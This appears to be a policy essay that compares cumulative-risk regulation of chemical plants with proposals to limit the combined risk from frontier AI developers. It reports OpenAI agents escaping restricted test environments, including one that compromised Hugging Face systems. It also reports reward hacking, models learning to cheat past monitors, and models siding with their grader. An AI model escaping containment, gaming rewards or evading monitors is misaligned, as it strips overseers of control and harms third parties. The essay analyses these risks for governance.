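New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors can check whether a developer follows its framework, but they have no limit on the industry's combined risk to check the framework against. Developers below New York's revenue threshold can still add to that risk.

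All four sets of rules therefore regulate each developer separately. California's rules come closest to treating developers as a group, because one office receives information from several of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, both proposed federal rules in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's plan, under which each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, and an agency could block risky models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for being much vaguer about how thresholds would be defined, how measurements would be made and who would do the assessing than about overriding state laws. A limit on total risk across developers would also need these three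 things to be specified.

### The plans for shared limits in late 2026

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes two methods that Amodei suggested in September for pacing frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. By November, Amodei preferred the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Under this plan, an agency could stop a company from training a model, even for internal use.

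That would be a much stronger power than HSE's advisory role in planning. But the agency would apply the same test to every developer, so a tenth company could pass it as easily as the first. Limiting computing power would have made it easier to cap a total, because computing power, unlike capabilities, can be added up across companies and divided among them.

The speed limit works the same way. Each developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days and, according to Parekh, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if rapid self-improvement took six more generations of models, which Häggström considered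 optimistic, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

Amodei's outline would divide liability among companies after harm has occurred, but not the risk beforehand. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that developers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Courts could then share out the cost of a disaster, provided that the companies could pay and the courts still existed.

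In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a series of limits and could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

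They wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind. When one of its AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, and said that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. A common limit would help with that problem, which Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning its absolute commitment. However, it would restrict only how capable the most advanced model could be, not how many companies could have models at the limit, so twenty such companies would comply as fully as two.

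OpenAI's suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a way to compare developers and published OpenAI's own results. To calculate it, researchers give the model a long text and record the probability p that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. For T such pieces,

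loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better model might give it one in six, for a perplexity of 6, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both before they could share a limit.

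Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't measure the effects of the later stage of training, in which models learn through trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Companies could also easily game the measure, and a limit would push them to do more of that later training instead.

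Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan and Pachocki discussed perplexity as a measure for individual models, and neither used it to define a total for the industry. It would be a poor basis for a total, since adding two models' scores gives a meaningless number. Under a shared minimum perplexity, every developer could keep making its models more capable through later training, and new developers could enter at the same limit.

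## Whether frontier AI developers are a comparable cluster

Like the firms at Canvey, each frontier AI developer works to its own limit, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. In most other respects the developers are harder to treat as a cluster, because the hazard has no fixed location and nobody can estimate the chance of failure with much confidence. Several researchers have written about how the risks from different AI models combine. The comparison with chemical plants and reactors is an inference from their work and the historical record, except where a named author makes it.

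### The case for the comparison

Frontier AI developers are few enough to list. In October 2025, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). A catastrophe at any of them could harm people who never agreed to the risk, which strengthens Khlaaf and West's objection to companies setting their own tolerances. Canvey's residents had not chosen their risk either, but they could object at a planning inquiry.

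Researchers have also noticed that nobody controls the total risk. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticised frameworks for classifying models in a way that overlooks catastrophes several models cause together. Williams and colleagues warn that companies could each make a small, apparently reasonable increase in risk and together produce a large one. They think this could easily go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists measuring this accumulation among the field's unsolved problems.

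This is close to Braine's complaint about the Canvey refineries. HSE accepted the refineries because they would add little to the existing risk, but it also demanded improvements at the existing plants. At least six of the thirteen AI frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models, which in practice could let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to allow this because a competitor had killed more passengers.

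### The case against it

Adding up the risks at Canvey made sense because the plants could have separate accidents. The main danger from advanced AI may instead be a single event, in which a technology that nobody fully understands escapes human control. It would then matter little which company's model escaped first. Closing the Canvey gas terminal would have removed about a third of the risk there, but closing one AI developer might barely reduce the risk if its rivals reached the same point a few months later. Adding up five companies' estimates would mean adding five guesses about the same event, and assigning each company a share of the total would not control the risk.

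Unlike a chlorine tank, a developer might also reduce the risk from its rivals. Anthropic's first policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. If one company's models help to defend against another's, its presence could reduce the total risk, and a rule that kept it out of the industry would then increase that risk.

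Khlaaf and West consider comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons largely unfounded, partly because AI supports decisions or automates tasks and is not itself a weapon. Their point applies to chemicals too, because a tank of ammonia is dangerous in a few well-understood ways, while the danger from a general-purpose model depends on who uses it and what they connect it to.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could calculate the total risk and divide it among the companies as precisely as a regulator could for three chemical plants, but they are weaker reasons for leaving the total unmonitored. The single-event argument also assumes that the companies are interchangeable, but whether a second company repeats the first one's failure depends on how similar their models and safeguards are.

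The fact that its rivals would have caused the same harm does not excuse a company either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could correctly say that its precautions would not have prevented the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

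### Who is exposed and where the hazard ends

The risk at Canvey fell mainly on people within a few miles, and a family could escape it by moving. An engineered epidemic or an AI system outside human control could reach anyone, so a map of risk contours would be useless. But if everybody is exposed to every developer, the total risk is simpler to state, because one figure could serve for the whole population. At Canvey, Braine objected that an average for the whole area hid the risk to the homes beside the terminal.

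Lesser harms are spread less evenly. Williams and colleagues expect that harm from bad medical advice, or from models helping people to attempt suicide, will grow with the number of users. Users therefore bear more of this risk than other people, and most of them chose to use the product.

The hazard from an AI model can spread beyond its developer's site, and a copy of the model can be as capable as the original, whereas a chlorine cloud becomes more dilute as it spreads. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent left a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for many developers. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do.

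The nearest equivalent in the chemical industry is a domino effect, since a failure at one company caused damage at another. British domino groups depend on how close sites are, but distance matters very little on the internet. Williams and colleagues also suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control. Even without an escape, an attacker could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. The total risk could then exceed the sum of the companies' own estimates, as it did for the three invented plants.

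### Estimates, inspectors and new entrants

Analysts of chemical plants had records of how often tanks and pipes failed, but the Rijnmond results were still uncertain by a factor of ten or more. For AI, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so past experience is of little help.

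Some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe can be counted. OpenAI's agents escaped restricted test environments at least twice in 2026, in July and September. If escapes continued at two a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 1 in 500 if one escape in 1,000 led to one, or 1 in 500,000 if one in a million did. Both rates are illustrative, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to help choose between them.

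HSE could inspect every plant at Canvey, but it still learned about the terminal's broken alarms from a former employee. No AI regulator has that much access to every developer. The thirteen organisations include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Shanghai AI Lab in China, as well as the American companies. A national regulator would have no more power over foreign developers than HSE had over French reactors. Rival developers cannot fully check each other's safeguards either, because companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders cannot always infer them from a model's behaviour.

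The number of developers isn't fixed either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised frameworks in Seoul and four joined later, but it counted only twelve with published policies. Who counts as a developer is also unclear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies adapt existing models and build them into their own products, which blurs the distinction between producers and users. A new refinery needed land, planning permission and years of construction, so the authorities had plenty of warning. A company that starts from a downloadable model can enter the field much faster.

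### Do developers share causes of failure?

A single earthquake could damage several neighbouring chemical plants. AI developers could similarly all be affected by a flaw in a method they share for making their products.

Most developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Models sometimes learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that documents published with recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI record this behaviour.

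If developers penalise the cheating that an automated monitor detects, models may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Several companies could take this obvious precaution, see detected cheating fall and all wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem, in which case the safeguard itself would be the common cause of their error.

Recent work on training helps to explain why similar traits might appear at different companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) analyses a common method in which a model makes several attempts at each task and training strengthens those that score above average. For each batch of tasks, the weight that training gives to a behaviour grows by

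Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average on a standardised scale, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If Ā is 0.5, a behaviour found in 2 per cent of attempts gains 0.01 × κη, while one found in 20 per cent gains ten times as much. The change in a behaviour therefore depends on how common it was at the start and how much the scoring favours it. The Beam researchers made better predictions using both than using starting frequency alone.

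If this holds generally, two developers' models should develop similar traits when they start with similar habits and are rewarded for similar results. Their starting habits may already be converging. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in a 2026 interview that all models with downloadable weights write like Claude because many developers train them on its output. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese article by 张 about the interview, reports that Schulman found this monoculture worrying. A shared writing style is harmless, but training on another model's output might also spread a dangerous habit.

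A trait can spread even if developers don't deliberately reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a very simple simulated model whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high-quality actions and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe how to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy mathematical model, that reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training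 is varied enough. Companies that make their training more varied to improve their models could therefore all encourage the same tendency without copying one another.

Some evidence counts against treating frontier AI developers as a comparable cluster. Apollo and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with their grader, and less with users or developers, as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Developers' methods also differ in some ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes OpenAI's training in desirable traits as fundamentally different from Anthropic's approach, which relies on a written constitution.

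The developers' failures are therefore probably linked, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly. Using different training methods may weaken that link less than one would hope. HSE gave a similar warning about differently designed back-up systems in nuclear plants.

### Five developers with equal limits

Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic failure, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. All figures in this example are illustrative. The table compares independent failures with fully shared ones, where a single cause makes all five developers fail together. In the middle column, a tenth of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent.

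| | Independent | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company fails in a given year | 0.50% | 0.46% | 0.10% |
| All five fail in a given year | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least one company fails within ten years | 4.9% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| All five fail in the same year within ten years | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Adding the five companies' risks together gives a total of 0.5 per cent a year. If the cause is fully shared, the true chance of a catastrophe is only a fifth of that, because addition counts the same bad year five times, but in that year every company's safeguards fail at once. If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance of at least one failure is almost the same as if the risks were independent, but the chance that all five fail together is a hundred billion times higher.

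Whether it is safer for the companies to be alike depends on how much harm one failure would do. If any single failure would cause extinction, five identical companies would carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, compared with 0.5 per cent for five different ones. But if humanity could recover as long as one company's systems stayed under control, five companies that failed independently would carry a negligible risk, while five with a fully shared cause of failure would still carry a risk of 0.1 per cent.

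If five companies share a total risk limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and their failures are independent, each can have a risk of only about 1 in 5,000. If their failures were fully linked, each could have the whole 1 in 1,000. This creates a problem for anyone setting limits, because a company could ask for a limit five times as lenient on the grounds that its safeguards would fail along with everyone else's.

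Extinction also differs from an explosion at Canvey because it can happen only once. Adding the companies' risks together is still accurate enough when the risks are small, but it is misleading when they are large. If each of five companies had an independent 25 per cent chance of causing extinction over some period, addition would give 1.25 expected extinctions, while the actual chance of extinction would be 76 per cent.

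Withdrawing one of those companies would reduce the chance by 8 percentage points, from 76 to 68 per cent, although the company's own risk was 25 per cent. If a regulator held each company responsible only for the reduction its own withdrawal would achieve, the five shares would add up to about 40 points, and no company would be responsible for almost half the danger. This gap does not depend on the usual argument that an attacker could switch to a rival's model, because the models in this example cannot substitute for each other.

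### Applying the historical methods

At Canvey, HSE required particular works from each firm, which of all the methods depends least on numerical estimates. To do the same with AI developers, a regulator would need to know which precautions help and have the power to require them. The developers have room to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against established risk-management practice and found that a company that adopted the best existing practice from each of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that, in several places, the frameworks fall short of even the basic standards of a mature industry such as nuclear power.

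A good score for a written policy does not show how much the policy reduces risk. Some technical precautions are at an early stage. Hu and colleagues developed a way to confine what a model learns, when monitors catch it cheating, to a removable part of the model. Removing that part prevented cheating, including some that the monitors had missed, but the method was tested only on small models with simple monitors. A regulator that required every company to install the same safeguard could create a new common cause of failure. Even a good list of safety improvements would not limit the total risk if more developers kept entering the field.

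Sharing a limit among companies by throughput, as a British committee did with tonnes of cargo at ports, would suit harms that grow with use. If a regulator tolerated 1,000 serious injuries a year from bad medical advice by chatbots, a company with 60 per cent of the relevant conversations would be allowed 600, and one with 10 per cent, 100. The regulator would need reliable figures on use and a way to trace injuries back to conversations.

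The method fails for the most serious risks. The agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems was in a test, so counting customers' conversations would have missed it. Measuring computing power would cover internal models, but the same amount can go into a harmless system or a dangerous one. A company could also get a larger allowance by growing, as a port could by handling more cargo.

A ceiling on the sum, like the one the Dutch government adopted in the 1980s, would require an authority to choose a total and every developer to estimate its risk in the same way. Campos and colleagues describe something similar within a single company, treating its risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that concentrates on coding might allocate more of that budget to the risk of cyberattacks. They do not divide a budget among companies, but the arithmetic would be the same. If the ceiling for the industry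 were 1 in 1,000 a year, the Dutch rule would give each developer a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000. Together, the twenty companies that eventually made the Seoul promises could then reach almost twice the ceiling.

An advantage of the ceiling is that the regulator would not need to know how strongly the companies' failures were linked, because the sum of complete estimates is an upper limit regardless. But the ceiling would not prevent all the companies from failing together, and it would depend on honest estimates. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* says that companies may already underestimate their risks to stay below a threshold. They would be more tempted to do so if every risk they admitted used up part of their allowance.

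A safety contour works because risk falls with distance, so planners can keep homes outside it. They cannot draw such a line around AI developers. A government could instead draw boundaries around what it wants to protect, for instance by forbidding any developer to connect its models to the controls of an electricity grid. This would reduce some risks regardless of which company's model failed. But a ban on connections would not have stopped the agent that reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown vulnerability. Testing each developer separately at the boundary, as in the Waalhaven, would not limit the combined risk either.

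The reactor method, which sets a limit for each plant, is closest to what AI developers already do. HSE's reasons for choosing it also apply to AI, because competing companies propose new models one at a time and nobody knows how safe future designs will be. A regulator would need to decide what counts as a plant and set one standard for all companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that companies apply their thresholds differently. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds based on a model's capabilities often neglect conditions outside the model, such as who might want to misuse it.

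A separate limit for each developer would let the total risk grow with the number of developers. So would a principle used by European transport regulators, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. HSE could estimate how many modern reactors would match the danger at Canvey, but no comparable estimate exists for AI developers. A limit for each reactor also assumes that, after an accident at one, the operators of the others can look for the same fault and correct it. Other AI developers could not do this if one developer's failure caused extinction.
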